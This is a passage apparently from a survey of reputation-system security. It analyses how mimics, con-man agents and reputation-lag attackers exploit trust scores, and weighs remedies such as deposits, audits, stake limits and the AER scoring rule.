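The theorem does not specify when the collapse happens, and it may come long after a mimic has taken what it wanted. The theorem also assumes that customers remember every signal and update by Bayes' rule. It applies only if the committed behaviour is not already an equilibrium of the single interaction, and this condition is the most useful part for design. If honesty were the best choice in each interaction taken alone, agents would have no incentive for small lapses, and a good reputation could last. Deposits and audits are meant to make honesty the best choice in each interaction.

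### Trust rebuilt, then betrayed again

Phelan's model lets a player's type change during the game, whereas in the shop's game it is fixed from the start. Households decide each period whether to produce. A low-tax government always takes a fixed share of what they make, while an opportunistic one can take the same share or confiscate everything. Households can't see which type they face, and either type may replace the other without notice. The model also fits an account that changes hands or a company that gets new managers.

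With fixed types, a patient opportunist in this model never confiscates, because doing so once would expose it for good. Phelan proves that this result fails if there is any chance, however small, that the government's type changes. After a confiscation, households know that the government was opportunistic, but a better one may have replaced it since. Their trust can therefore recover, so the government no longer loses it permanently by confiscating.

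Phelan proves that there is only one equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current level of trust, and solves for it. For example, suppose that producing a good worth 1 costs a household 0.6, the normal tax is 25 per cent, the discount factor is 0.95, and each type has a 2 per cent chance per period of being replaced by the other. A household makes 0.15 under the normal tax and loses 0.6 under confiscation, so it will produce only if the risk of confiscation is 20 per cent or less.

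| Periods since the last confiscation | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 77% | 25% |
| 11 | 98% | 96% |
| 12 or more | 100% | 100% |

Households nonetheless become safer over time. During the recovery they face a total risk of 20 per cent per period, because the remaining opportunists confiscate more often but become rarer among governments with clean records. After twelve quiet periods the risk drops to 3 per cent, and then to 2. A long clean record is good evidence that a randomly chosen government won't confiscate, but an opportunist with such a record is certain to do so.

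This happens because trust has a ceiling. While trust is still growing, a quiet period brings the government more production to tax later, just enough to make it indifferent between waiting and confiscating. Once every household produces, confiscation is most tempting, and another quiet period can't raise trust any further. With these numbers, taxing honestly forever would be worth 0.25 × 20 = 5, against 1 from a confiscation, so by the basic condition for permanent exclusion, the government should have stayed honest.

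Phelan also describes a remedy in which households refuse to produce for a fixed time after any confiscation, whatever they currently believe, and then trust the government fully. The government would lose tax revenue worth about 2.1 in the example, more than it gains by confiscating, so it would stay honest once the penalty period was over. Thousands of separate households would find it hard to keep to this rule, but a software system can apply it automatically, provided that the offender can't come back under another name.

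### What newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines that proviso. In its model, members of a large population meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names freely. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly until they have earned good standing. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better, so when people can drop a bad name, the resulting distrust of newcomers leaves everyone worse off.

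In the running example, let N be the value of a new name on the day its owner adopts it. A betrayer who starts again in the next period gets G + 0.95N, and an honest participant in full standing has 20, so betrayal is unprofitable if G + 0.95N is at most 20. If G is 12, N can be at most 8.4. Under the original rule, a new name earns nothing for nine periods and then has full standing, so N is 0.95⁹ × 20 = 12.6, which is 4.2 too high.

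An entry fee of 4.2 closes the gap, and so does lengthening probation from nine periods without income to 17. Honest newcomers lose about 4.2 either way, a third of what they could have expected to earn, because a system that can't distinguish them from returning cheats makes names less valuable to both by the same amount. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee lets members trust newcomers at once but shuts out people who expect to earn too little to justify it. They also propose free names that cannot be replaced. Each person could get only one per setting, and encryption would keep it separate from their legal identity.

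Lenders pass on the same cost through interest rates. In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, lenders know what proportion of new borrowers is risky but not which borrowers are, so the rate for a first loan rises with that proportion. If one newcomer in ten took the money and disappeared, the other nine would have to repay 11 per cent more for the lender to break even.

### Starting small

Limiting the stakes entrusted to newcomers lets them earn something while they prove themselves. Suppose honest pay and the gain from betrayal both rise with the stake, so a newcomer with a tenth of the full stake earns 0.1 by honest work or 1.2 by cheating.

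A flat limit can make matters worse. If newcomers start at a quarter of the full stake, an attacker can gain 3 each period by cheating under a new name, which is three times the income of an honest participant in full standing. The limit has to start very low and rise slowly. In the example, it can start at 3.5 per cent of the full stake and follow the formula 1 − 0.965ᵗ in period t, reaching half the full stake in period 20 and nine-tenths in period 65. The attacker then never gains more by cheating than by continuing honestly. Cheating under a new name each period earns 0.42 a time, or 8.4 in all, the same as an honest newcomer can expect. The limit rises by the same kind of formula as production in Phelan's model, where each increase in trust is just large enough to reward the last period without a betrayal.

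*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that stakes can also rise over time when one of the players chooses them. In its game, an adviser knows whether the truth is 0 or 1, and the person receiving the advice may secretly want an action that lies a distance b from the truth. If b is large and the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough, the best equilibrium for both sides has stakes that grow from one period to the next.

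Their payoffs determine how fast the stakes grow. A biased receiver who acts as the adviser wishes loses b² times the current stake, but keeps the adviser's trust for one more period and so avoids losing a quarter of the next stake by having to guess. For the receiver to be indifferent between keeping that trust and betraying it, the next stake must be 4b² times the current one. With b = 1, stakes quadruple every period. Stakes therefore start smaller and grow faster when the conflict of interest is larger, as Atakan and colleagues report.

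But this arrangement puts most of the stakes at the end, when a biased receiver has no future exchanges to protect. The two sides can share useful information before then, but the arrangement doesn't make the biased receiver honest. Honesty at full stakes also requires the relationship to continue at those stakes, as in the slow schedule above.

### Deposits

Unlike a fee, a deposit goes back to participants who exit honestly. Suppose the system requires a deposit for each name and keeps it after a betrayal. With the original nine periods of probation, a betrayer loses 8.03 plus the deposit, so a deposit of 4 is enough to deter a betrayal that gains 12. With a deposit of 11, newcomers could start in full standing without probation.

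| Rule for newcomers | Deters a gain of 12? | What an honest newcomer can expect to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nine periods without income | no | 12.6 |
| Nine periods without income and a fee of 4.2 | yes | 8.4 |
| Seventeen periods without income | yes | 8.4 |
| Slowly rising stake limit | yes | 8.4 |
| Nine periods without income and a deposit of 4 | yes | 12.6 |
| Deposit of 11, full standing at once | yes | 20 |

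The deposit figures assume that the money earns enough interest to compensate its owner for the wait. Without interest, a deposit of 4 costs its owner 0.2 per period, a fifth of the income from good standing, and a deposit of 11 costs more than half of that income. Even with full interest, people who can't raise the money are shut out. The deposit also has to scale with the largest possible gain. In the earlier case, where one task in fifty offers 40, a deposit of 4 doesn't deter betrayal on that task.

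Deposits can also support a reputation instead of replacing it. *Collateral and Reputation (2025)* models a borrower who deals with a new group of lenders each period. The lenders see whether the borrower has ever defaulted and estimate how likely the borrower is to be honest. Owning an asset to pledge makes the borrower more willing to borrow and build up a record. This holds only if the asset's price is neither very low nor very high compared with the borrower's other income. Otherwise, the borrower would rather sell the asset.

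### Ratings weighted by value

Setting a deposit or stake limit requires deciding how much a participant can be trusted with. Gaur and Sharma propose weighting each rating by the value of the transaction, which is one way to address value imbalance, where a participant earns trust on small transactions and then cheats on a large one.

Suppose a seller with 20 successful sales of £1 each now offers an item for £50. The ordinary Beta score is 21/22, or 0.95. If the system instead weights each past sale by its price relative to the current one, the 20 sales add up to 20/50 = 0.4 of a success, and the score is 1.4/2.4 = 0.58, close to a newcomer's 0.5. If the seller then cheats, that sale counts fifty times as much as each honest one.

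Weighting reputation by transaction value puts honest sellers of cheap goods at a disadvantage. Someone selling £1 items needs fifty times as many sales as someone selling £50 items to earn the same trust. One accident on an unusually large order can also wipe out years of small successes. Two accomplices can inflate their scores by selling to each other at high prices, unless the platform charges a commission that makes this expensive.

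Value weighting may not help in a weighted vote. Suppose the ten agents of the earlier example earned their records on tasks worth a fiftieth of the next one. Each mimic's log-odds weight falls from 3.04 to ln(1.4) = 0.34, but each honest agent's weight also falls, from 0.37 to 0.07. The three mimics still win, 1.01 to 0.47. The adjustment protects the vote only if the honest agents have proved themselves on more valuable tasks than the mimics have. If the honest agents' 20 answers had been at full value, they would have kept their combined weight of 2.57 and won, 2.57 to 1.01.

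### Random audits

The analysis so far assumes that every betrayal is discovered. Where checking is expensive, a system can instead audit a random share of contributions. Let q be the chance that an audit exposes a given lie. If exposure means permanent exclusion, a liar loses this period's honest income of 1 for certain and future income worth 19 with probability q. Lying is profitable if the gain G exceeds 1 + 19q. To deter a gain of 12, the system must audit at least 58 per cent of tasks. Deterring a gain of 5 requires auditing only 21 per cent, so it makes sense to audit valuable tasks more often. For a gain above 20, even auditing every task is not enough.

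If a liar can return after ten periods, exposure costs only 7.03 in future income, so even complete auditing can't deter a lie that gains 12. A deposit has to make up the rest of the penalty, and it must be larger when audits are rarer.

| Share of tasks audited | Deposit needed to deter a gain of 12 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 25% | 37 |
| 10% | 103 |

Replacing audits with large penalties saves the work of checking, but it requires deposits that few honest newcomers would put up. At an audit rate of 25 per cent, the deposit is already nearly twice what permanent good standing is worth.

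Mistaken verdicts also cost honest participants income. Deterrence requires that the audit rate times the total penalty be at least G − 1, which is 11 here. If auditors wrongly condemn 1 per cent of the honest work they examine, an honest participant loses about 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 per period, or 11 per cent of its income. This loss is the same in every row of the table, so changing the mix of audits and deposits doesn't reduce it, and only more accurate audits or a smaller gain from betrayal would.

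Auditing established participants less than newcomers makes it easier for a mimic to profit from betrayal. *Monitoring and Reputation (1991)* finds a similar drop in monitoring in lending, where new borrowers go to banks that monitor them and may later borrow directly from the market. The credit record they earned under monitoring helps predict what they will do without it, but that prediction fails for a mimic, who behaves well because someone is watching. If a system audits 58 per cent of tasks at first and 10 per cent once a participant has proved itself, the gain needed to make lying worthwhile falls from 12 to 2.9 just as the participant's weight reaches its peak.

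Heavy penalties can also distort what honest advisers say. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals but fears that some true advice will make the adviser look biased. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. Audits avoid much of this problem if they compare advice with what happened, but make it worse if they punish advice for looking suspicious.

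### Gains outside the system

All these remedies rely on the attacker having something to lose, but inside the system a participant can lose only its standing and its deposit. In the example, these are worth 20 and 4. An attacker who stands to gain 1,000 outside the system, by sabotaging a competitor or breaking into computers, will accept that loss. To deter it, the deposit would have to be close to 1,000, about fifty times what an honest participant could earn over an unlimited future.

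An attacker of this kind may not value good standing for its own sake either. XZ Utils was an unpaid project, so Jia Tan would have lost no income by being expelled, and the backdoor was valuable for the machines it would have given access to. A longer probation would have added some months of labour to the attack. An entry fee that a volunteer could afford would have been trivial to a well-funded attacker.

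Stake limits still reduce the damage from each betrayal by such an attacker, and audits may catch the attacker early, but removing the profit requires action wherever the attacker collects it. Benabou and Laroque reach this conclusion for financial markets, where an adviser profits from a false announcement by trading on it. They argue that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed when truthfulness is hard to verify. A regulator can impose such restrictions because it knows where the insider's profit will appear, but the operator of a reputation system usually doesn't know who will profit from a lie, or how.

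## How do attackers exploit the way scores are updated?

An attacker who knows how a system calculates its score can misbehave indefinitely and still look trustworthy. Suppose the system uses an exponential average with a forgetting factor of 0.9, so that each new act has a weight of 0.1, and the attacker lies whenever its score is at least 0.95 and is otherwise honest. A lie at 0.95 lowers the score to 0.855. Each honest act then closes a tenth of the gap between the score and 1, so the attacker can lie again after ten or eleven honest acts. The wait settles into alternating between ten and eleven acts, which allows two lies in every 23 acts, or about one in twelve, without the score ever falling below 0.85.

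A system that expelled everyone below 0.85 would never expel this mimic, but it would expel many honest participants, who can't choose when they fail. Two failures within six acts of each other are enough to bring a perfect score below 0.85. A participant who fails at random on one act in twenty, much less often than the mimic lies, will probably fall below 0.85 within their first hundred acts.

A betrayal is profitable when the gain exceeds the income lost during recovery. If a score of 0.85 is enough to keep getting work, this mimic loses no income, so even a small gain makes betrayal profitable.

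Attackers can repeatedly exploit any update rule that is public, is forgiving and ignores the stakes of a task. A public rule lets participants work out their own scores. Under a forgiving rule, some number N of honest acts is always enough to repair the damage from a lie. If the rule also ignores stakes, honest acts on trivial tasks repair as much as honest acts on important ones. An attacker can therefore lie on a valuable task, do up to N trivial tasks honestly, and lie again, for as long as the system runs. Switching to a different formula with the same three properties changes N but does not prevent this cycle.

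### The con-man's cycle

Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), study the simplest version of this cycle, which they call the con-man attack. The con-man cooperates θ times, defects once, and starts again. With C for cooperation and D for defection, its behaviour is written (C^θ D)⁺, where the plus sign means one or more repetitions. If θ is 3, the string begins CCCDCCCD. As a real-world example, they describe an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a rating above 90 per cent.

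They simulated 400 interactions between a con-man and an agent that kept a trust score for it, using three published trust models whose scores run from −1 to 1. They tested each model against con-men with θ set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40.

In Yu and Singh's model, published in 2000, a defection lowers an agent's score much more than a cooperation raises it. With the settings in the simulation, each cooperation closes 5 per cent of the gap between a positive score and 1, while a defection at a high score doubles the gap. Fourteen cooperations are enough to halve it again. The con-men with θ above 10 all ended up trusted.

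Regret, a model for online trading, takes a weighted average of past ratings, where a cooperation counts as 1, a defection as −1, and newer ratings count for more. The con-man's score settled at 0.66 for θ = 5 and rose with θ, reaching 0.95 for θ = 40. These values are almost exactly the unweighted averages of the ratings: five cooperations and one defection average 0.67. The score therefore correctly reflected how often the con-man cooperated, but it can't be used to predict when the next defection will come or how much harm it will do.

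FIRE modifies Regret so that a rating's weight halves every five interactions, which makes the score an exponential average. The con-man with θ = 5 kept a score between 0.56 and 0.73, and the one with θ = 40 never fell below 0.74. A single defection can't lower a perfect score below 0.74, so a con-man that waits long enough between defections always starts its recovery from a high score.

In the simulations, θ was fixed in advance. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White analyse a cleverer con-man that defects whenever its score reaches a threshold T, like the mimic that waits for 0.95. They derive how many times it must cooperate for each defection.

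| Model | Cooperations per defection | T = 0.8 | T = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh (α = 0.05, β = −0.5) | ln(1+β)/ln(1−α) | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Regret | less than (1+T)/(1−T) | 9 | 39 |
| FIRE (λ = 8) | λ ln[(2e^(1/λ) − 1 − T)/(1−T)] − 1 | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| Beta score | T/(1−T) | 4 | 19 |

In Yu and Singh's model, α is the share of the gap between the current score and the maximum that a cooperation closes, and β sets the size of the punishment. The threshold cancels out because a defection from a high score multiplies this gap by the same factor, whatever the exact score. In FIRE, λ sets how slowly old ratings lose weight. The Beta score runs from 0 to 1 and Regret's from −1 to 1, so a Beta score of 0.95 corresponds to 0.9 in Regret, where the con-man also needs at most 19 cooperations.

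At the higher threshold, a con-man needs far fewer cooperations under FIRE than under Regret because FIRE discounts the last defection sooner. The faster discounting is meant to make the score respond to changes in behaviour, and the score does drop more sharply after a defection. But it also recovers more quickly, which helps a con-man who plans to defect again.

Salehi-Abari and White rate Regret and the Beta score as more vulnerable than FIRE or Yu and Singh's model, because the con-man can plan its cycle without knowing any of the system's settings. Against the other two, it needs the settings to calculate the shortest safe cycle. This protection is modest, since a con-man that doesn't know the settings can cooperate for longer than necessary.

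The formulas for FIRE and the Beta score assume that the con-man defects exactly when its score reaches the threshold, though in practice its last cooperation usually carries the score slightly past it. Salehi-Abari and White mark this simplification for further investigation in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, the technical report with the full proofs. The error looks small. For the mimic that waits for a score of 0.95, the FIRE formula gives 10.1 honest acts per lie, and the actual average is 10.5.

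### AER and the rising price of forgiveness

Salehi-Abari and White's remedy, which they later named AER, changes the scoring rule after each defection so that trust grows more slowly and the next defection reduces it more. They compare this to a baker who, each time a miller delivers bad flour, cuts the order further and waits for more good deliveries before raising it again.

AER starts from Yu and Singh's model and updates its two settings at every defection:

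α becomes α(1 − |β|), and β becomes β − γ(1 + β).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast punishments grow. In the 2009 simulations, every con-man from θ = 5 to θ = 40 ended with a low score, although longer cycles took longer to expose. The 2010 analysis proves that the number of cooperations needed to recover grows without limit as defections accumulate, so no fixed cycle can work forever.

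The cost rises very quickly. With α = 0.1, β = −0.2 and γ = 0.1, one of the tested combinations, the formula gives the following costs.

| Defection | Cooperations needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 1st | 4 |
| 2nd | 8 |
| 3rd | 15 |
| 5th | 66 |
| 7th | 419 |
| 10th | about 13,600 |

They first simulated the 2009 version of the rule, in which α climbs slowly back towards its original value while the participant cooperates. They proved resistance for the 2010 version, in which α and β change only at defections and never recover, and the proof relies on this.

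That permanence harms honest participants. Suppose someone fails by accident once in every hundred acts. After the fifth accident, the 99 good acts before the next one are more than enough for the score to recover. After the sixth, recovery takes 159 good acts, so the next accident comes too early, and the score sinks from then on. A lower accident rate only postpones this, because the number of good acts needed keeps growing. Any participant with a constant accident rate will eventually have too few good acts between accidents to recover, even though Salehi-Abari and White call AER forgiving because some number of cooperations always restores trust.

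An attacker who can easily get new names can avoid most of the penalty. With the same settings, a new name needs 16 cooperations to reach a score of 0.8. The attacker's best plan is to defect three times under each name and then drop it. Each name then lasts 29 acts, so the attacker can keep defecting about once in ten acts indefinitely. Under Yu and Singh's original rule, it could have defected about once in three, so AER still helps, but it no longer stops the cycle. AER also does not prevent the first con, and Salehi-Abari and White state that they aimed only to prevent repeat cons, not to identify a con-man before the first one.

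### Reputation lag

The con-man's score drops immediately after each defection unless reputation lag delays the drop. Lag can occur because the victim takes time to recognize the defection, as when a buyer waits two weeks for a parcel that never comes. It can also occur because the victim's experience takes time to reach other people.

Sirur and Muller model slow communication in *The Reputation Lag Attack*. Each pair of users exchanges news at random moments, at an average rate that can differ between pairs. The attacker gets occasional chances to treat one user well, cheat one user, or do nothing. Only that user learns of the act at first, and the news then spreads as users talk. Every report carries a unique label, so nobody counts the same act twice. Each user applies a judgement function to the good and bad acts they know about, and deals with the attacker as long as the result is at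 least zero. The function can take any form in which good acts raise the result, bad acts lower it, and a stranger is acceptable.

In this model, a reputation lag attack occurs when the attacker profits more than it would have if every user had learned everything instantly. Suppose ten users each accept a seller until they know of more bad deals than good ones, and all ten have heard about one good deal. If news travelled instantly, the seller could cheat twice before everyone refused to deal with it. If no news spreads during the exploitation phase, it can cheat each user twice, or 20 times in total.

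Sirur and Muller prove that the best order of actions in such an attack is to behave well first, wait for the good news to spread, and then cheat as much as possible. This order works because more users have time to hear about a good act if it happens earlier, and fewer have time to hear about a bad act if it happens later. The proof derives the build phase and the exploitation phase that follows it from the way news travels, rather than assuming them.

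The result depends on scores that don't decay. If old acts count for less, the attacker's good reputation fades during the wait. Sirur and Muller suggest decay as a simple defence for this reason, but they did not analyse how well it works. Decay also makes lies fade, as the one-in-twelve cycle shows, so a system that adopts it replaces one large burst of cheating with steady, low-level cheating.

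They also prove that faster communication between users never helps an attacker that has finished building its reputation and is only cheating. But during the build phase, faster communication also spreads the attacker's good reputation, so it can start cheating sooner.

Finally, Sirur and Muller show that deciding whether an attacker can cheat a given number of times is NP-hard, even if the attacker knows in advance exactly when every pair of users will talk. A fast general method for solving this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Sirur and Muller conclude that the optimal attacker is computationally unfeasible. This should give designers little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need an optimal plan. It could, for example, always cheat the user who has heard the least bad news about it.

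### Value imbalance

Lag lets an attacker cheat more often, and value imbalance increases what it earns from each cheat. Suppose the one-in-twelve mimic is a seller that delivers £1 items honestly but takes the money for £50 items without sending them. In every 23 sales it delivers £21 worth of goods and steals £100, which is 83 per cent of what its customers paid, yet its score never drops below 0.85. The score accurately measures the share of sales that went well, but it doesn't show a buyer who is about to spend £50 that the seller has cheated on every £50 sale.

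The con-man model counts cooperations and defections but gives neither a value, so its results show how often an attacker can defect but not how much it can take. A rule could require a hundred cooperations for every defection, and the attacker could still profit if the defection is worth more than the cooperations cost.

### Attacks on five marketplace models

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, measured what such attacks would earn in a simulated market. The market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who used the attack being tested. Sellers offered goods from a set of 1,000 products, most of them cheap. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and honest ones kept 25 per cent of it as profit. A cheat shipped nothing and kept the whole price, so a fraudulent sale earned four times as much as an honest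 one at the same price. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them.

The test conditions favoured the defences, because buyers always reported honestly and, in models that used other people's experience, could see everyone's reports. Each run lasted 1,000 days, and the results cover the second half, when sales had become fairly stable.

Kerr and Cohen tested five published models. In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The Beta score combines the experience of all buyers. TRAVOS also uses the Beta distribution, but buyers consult others only until they have enough experience with a seller. In a later model by Yu and Singh, buyers also ask others when their own evidence is insufficient. Basic Trunits requires sellers to hold enough trust units to cover the value of each sale, and confiscates those units if they cheat.

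Two of the attacks are forms of mimicry. Sellers using the lag attack were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then opened a new account. Sellers using the value imbalance attack were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. For comparison, re-entry attackers cheated from the start and kept opening new accounts. The table gives the attackers' average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

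| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Several attacks at once | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Value imbalance was more profitable than honest selling in four of the five models. Sellers who used it against the Beta score sold only 80 per cent as much as honest sellers, and the profit figures imply that they stole about a fifth of the money they received. Basic Trunits resisted the attack because it raises and lowers trust in proportion to the value of the sale.

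TRAVOS did worse than the simpler Beta score against every attack that used a deliberate cheating strategy. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to the way TRAVOS limits the use of other buyers' reports. Once buyers had enough experience with a seller, they stopped using those reports, so each had to discover for themselves that the seller had begun to cheat. This might have helped if some reports had been false, but in this market they were all true.

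The lag attack was less successful. Against the Beta score it earned slightly less than random cheating, because buyers had already found reliable sellers by the time the attackers returned under new names. Re-entry, which has no build phase, did much better than the lag attack in four models and about as well in Yu and Singh's. When new names are free, honest work is often not worth an attacker's time. The comparison is confounded, though, because re-entry attackers also advertised products they could not supply, which gave them more chances to sell and kept buyers from finding honest sellers.

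Sirur and Muller object to how this experiment treats lag. Every sale, honest or not, had the same 14-day delay, and everyone learned the outcome as soon as the buyer did. They argue that re-entry was in effect a reputation lag attack too, because it also relied on cheating many buyers before the first complaints arrived. If so, the experiment underestimates the harm from lag.

Attackers can exploit a rule that isn't public if they have the resources to experiment. In the combined attack, they didn't know which model the market used, so they opened several accounts, tried a different attack on each, and left the unsuccessful ones idle. They earned between about three and 68 times as much as honest sellers.

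Honest participants can also manipulate sales. Sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts, and delivered every order, made between three and five times the normal profit. Buyers often choose at random between equally rated sellers, so sellers with more accounts win more sales. Kerr and Cohen call this tactic proliferation. It is a Sybil attack in which the sellers don't lie, so a record of their honesty wouldn't expose it.

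Kerr and Cohen chose the phase lengths and other settings arbitrarily and did not tune them, so a failed attack is little evidence that a system is secure, though a successful one does prove that a weakness exists. The 59 per cent for lag against the Beta score is the profit from one schedule, and a different mix of honest and dishonest days might have earned more.

### Attackers that find their own schedule

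A computer can search for a better schedule. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, in which an attacker in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For the exponential average, the state is the attacker's score s and the actions are honesty and lying. If honesty earns h, a lie earns g(s), and δ is the discount factor, the value of holding score s is

V(s) = max{h + δV(0.9s + 0.1), g(s) + δV(0.9s)}.

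Solving this equation gives the best action at every score. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can instead use reinforcement learning, trying actions, observing the rewards, and improving its estimate of each action's value in each state. Deep reinforcement learning stores those estimates in a neural network, which makes it practical when there are too many states to list.

In the simplest case, every lie earns the same and succeeds only if the score is at least 0.95, and the attacker wants as many successful lies as possible. Starting from a score of s, a lie followed by an honest act leaves 0.81s + 0.1, while the reverse order leaves 0.81s + 0.09. Lying as soon as the threshold allows is therefore always better, and a trained attacker could only rediscover the one-in-twelve cycle. Searching for a strategy becomes useful when stakes vary, when the attacker does not know the rule, or when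 a score depends on many other users.

Choo, Jiang and Yu, in *COMPARS* (2014), argue that testing two reputation systems against the same fixed attack is unfair, because each may be weak against a different attack. They instead compare how well each system withstands an attack tailored to it. Their simulated attacker is a seller who, before each sale, considers cheating and honesty, samples how the other users might behave next, and picks whichever option best serves its profit goal. They measure a system's resilience by the number of sales the attacker needs to reach that goal.

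One study examined attacks on three well-known reputation models in a market of 100 users. PeerTrust gives every newcomer a perfect score, so the attacker's best strategy was to cheat repeatedly from the start. A tester who assumed that attackers always build up a reputation first would have missed this strategy. EigenTrust relies on a few users trusted in advance, and it suffered most when users' feedback became unreliable, because those few could then praise bad service by mistake. When buyers demanded a higher score, the attacker had to work longer, and the time needed rose sharply once the required score was well above the average.

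These attackers probably fall short of the true worst case. By default they looked only one step ahead, so they could easily miss strategies such as making ten honest sales now to make a large theft possible later. Choo and colleagues also warn that different assumptions about users, profits and goals could change which model looks strongest.

*Learning attack mechanisms in Wireless Sensor Networks using Markov Decision Processes* (Parras and Zazo, 2019) applies the method to a system closer to the ten-agent vote. A group of sensors reports whether a radio channel is busy, and a central computer combines their reports using a weighted test designed to resist false ones. Parras and Zazo first calculated the optimal attack from a mathematical model of the defence. They then trained attackers with deep reinforcement learning, which does not require knowledge of the defence.

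The hand-written attacks used to evaluate this defence understated its weakness. Parras and Zazo report that a variation on them did significantly more damage, and the optimal attack sets the upper limit on damage within their model. The learned attackers offered a compromise between damage and computing time. Because Parras and Zazo knew the optimum, they could check how close the learned attacks came to it, which they could not have done by comparing them only with other people's attack schedules.

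Other researchers use similar methods to test reputation systems before they are deployed. *Modelling and Quantitative Verification of Reputation Systems Against Malicious Attackers* searches for unknown attacks and for the most damaging plan against a given system. Bidgoly and Torkladani (2016), in *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers*, extend this approach to attackers who can't observe everything and compare familiar attacks with the worst case, with Regret as one example. *Model checking of robustness properties in trust and reputation systems* checks whether formal models of the eBay, Beta and CORE scores satisfy stated robustness requirements. Bidgoly and Arabi (2023), in *Robustness evaluation of trust and reputation systems*, use deep reinforcement learning to evaluate robustness.

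Exact planning becomes impractical as the number of possible actions grows. In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems* (2019), Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman make this objection even for a single attacker, and they want to study groups of attackers. They instead sample 1 per cent of the possible attacks and keep the best. This method searches combinations of false ratings and ignores timing, so it can't discover a build phase, but it does find combinations a person might overlook.

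In one example, a provider ranked third out of five could add five false ratings through three reviewers. The search found a plan with only one rating in the provider's own favour, one against the provider in second place and three against the leader. The attacker's score barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63, but the leader's fell from 0.72 to 0.62, which put the attacker first. A monitor that checked only for suspicious rises in a provider's own score would have detected almost nothing.

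## How much harm can the best possible attacker do?

Simulations and searches show how much harm particular attacks do, but only a proof can rule out a worse one. Two lines of theory offer such proofs. Their results on mimicry are both correct, but differ because they assume different victims. In one, an adviser that gives honest ratings before it starts lying does no more harm than one that lies from the start, and often does less. In the other, an attacker that keeps repairing its credibility can harm a standard learning rule indefinitely, while one that always lies soon loses its influence.

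### Harm as lost information

In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) consider a user who asks an adviser about one seller after another. Each seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser knows which. An honest adviser reports the truth, while an attacker may report the opposite. Wang and colleagues measure harm by how much attackers reduce the information the user gets from the reports.

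The unit is the bit. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p it equals

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has 0.72, and a certain outcome has 0. Information leakage is how much a rating reduces the user's entropy so, despite the name, it is good for the user. If 80 per cent of advisers are honest and the rest always lie, a rating from a randomly chosen adviser lowers the user's entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, so it leaks 0.28 bits.

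This measure assumes an ideal user, who knows what share of advisers are honest and what strategy the attackers follow, and draws every conclusion that the ratings support. Such a user can learn as much from a known liar as from an honest adviser, by reversing everything the liar reports. *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the measure, illustrates this with a game played with one ace, one king and one queen. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If she knows that Bob always lies and he claims to have the queen, she can tell that he has the ace. To keep her uncertain, Bob must sometimes tell the truth.

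### What the user can check

The harm depends on whether the user later finds out which ratings were true. The 2016 paper calls users "blind" if they never find out and "aware" if they always do. "General" users are in between, and later judge each rating correctly with probability q.

Attackers gain nothing by building trust with a blind user, who can't tell a good record from a bad one. Each honest rating in the build phase only helps the user, by giving them one bit of information. If more than half of the advisers are honest, the most harmful strategy is to lie every time. If half or fewer are honest, attackers can make the ratings worthless by making exactly half of all ratings true. With 30 per cent honest advisers, for example, attackers would tell the truth two times in seven.

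A camouflage attack does little harm to an aware user, even though the user learns from the record. Suppose an adviser gives five ratings, 80 per cent of advisers are honest, and every attacker tells the truth for a while and then lies for the rest. While the attackers are truthful, the user gets a full bit from each rating. At the first lie, the user doesn't know which type of adviser is speaking and loses 0.72 bits. The user then checks that rating, learns the adviser's type, and reverses any later ratings from an attacker. The user therefore gets 4.28 of the 5 bits, whether the attackers switch at the first rating or at the fifth.

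To do more harm, an attacker has to remain unpredictable after its first lie. There are 32 possible patterns of true and false ratings over five rounds, and the most harmful attacker chooses at random among the 31 that contain at least one lie. Its first rating is therefore true with probability 15/31. While it has not yet lied, this probability falls to 7/15, 3/7, 1/3 and finally 0 in the later rounds. After its first lie, each rating is equally likely to be true or false. This leaves the user with 3.29 bits.

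The formulas also show when the aware user loses information.

| Rating | Bits lost if attackers lie only at the end | Bits lost if attackers always lie | Bits lost to the most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.71 |

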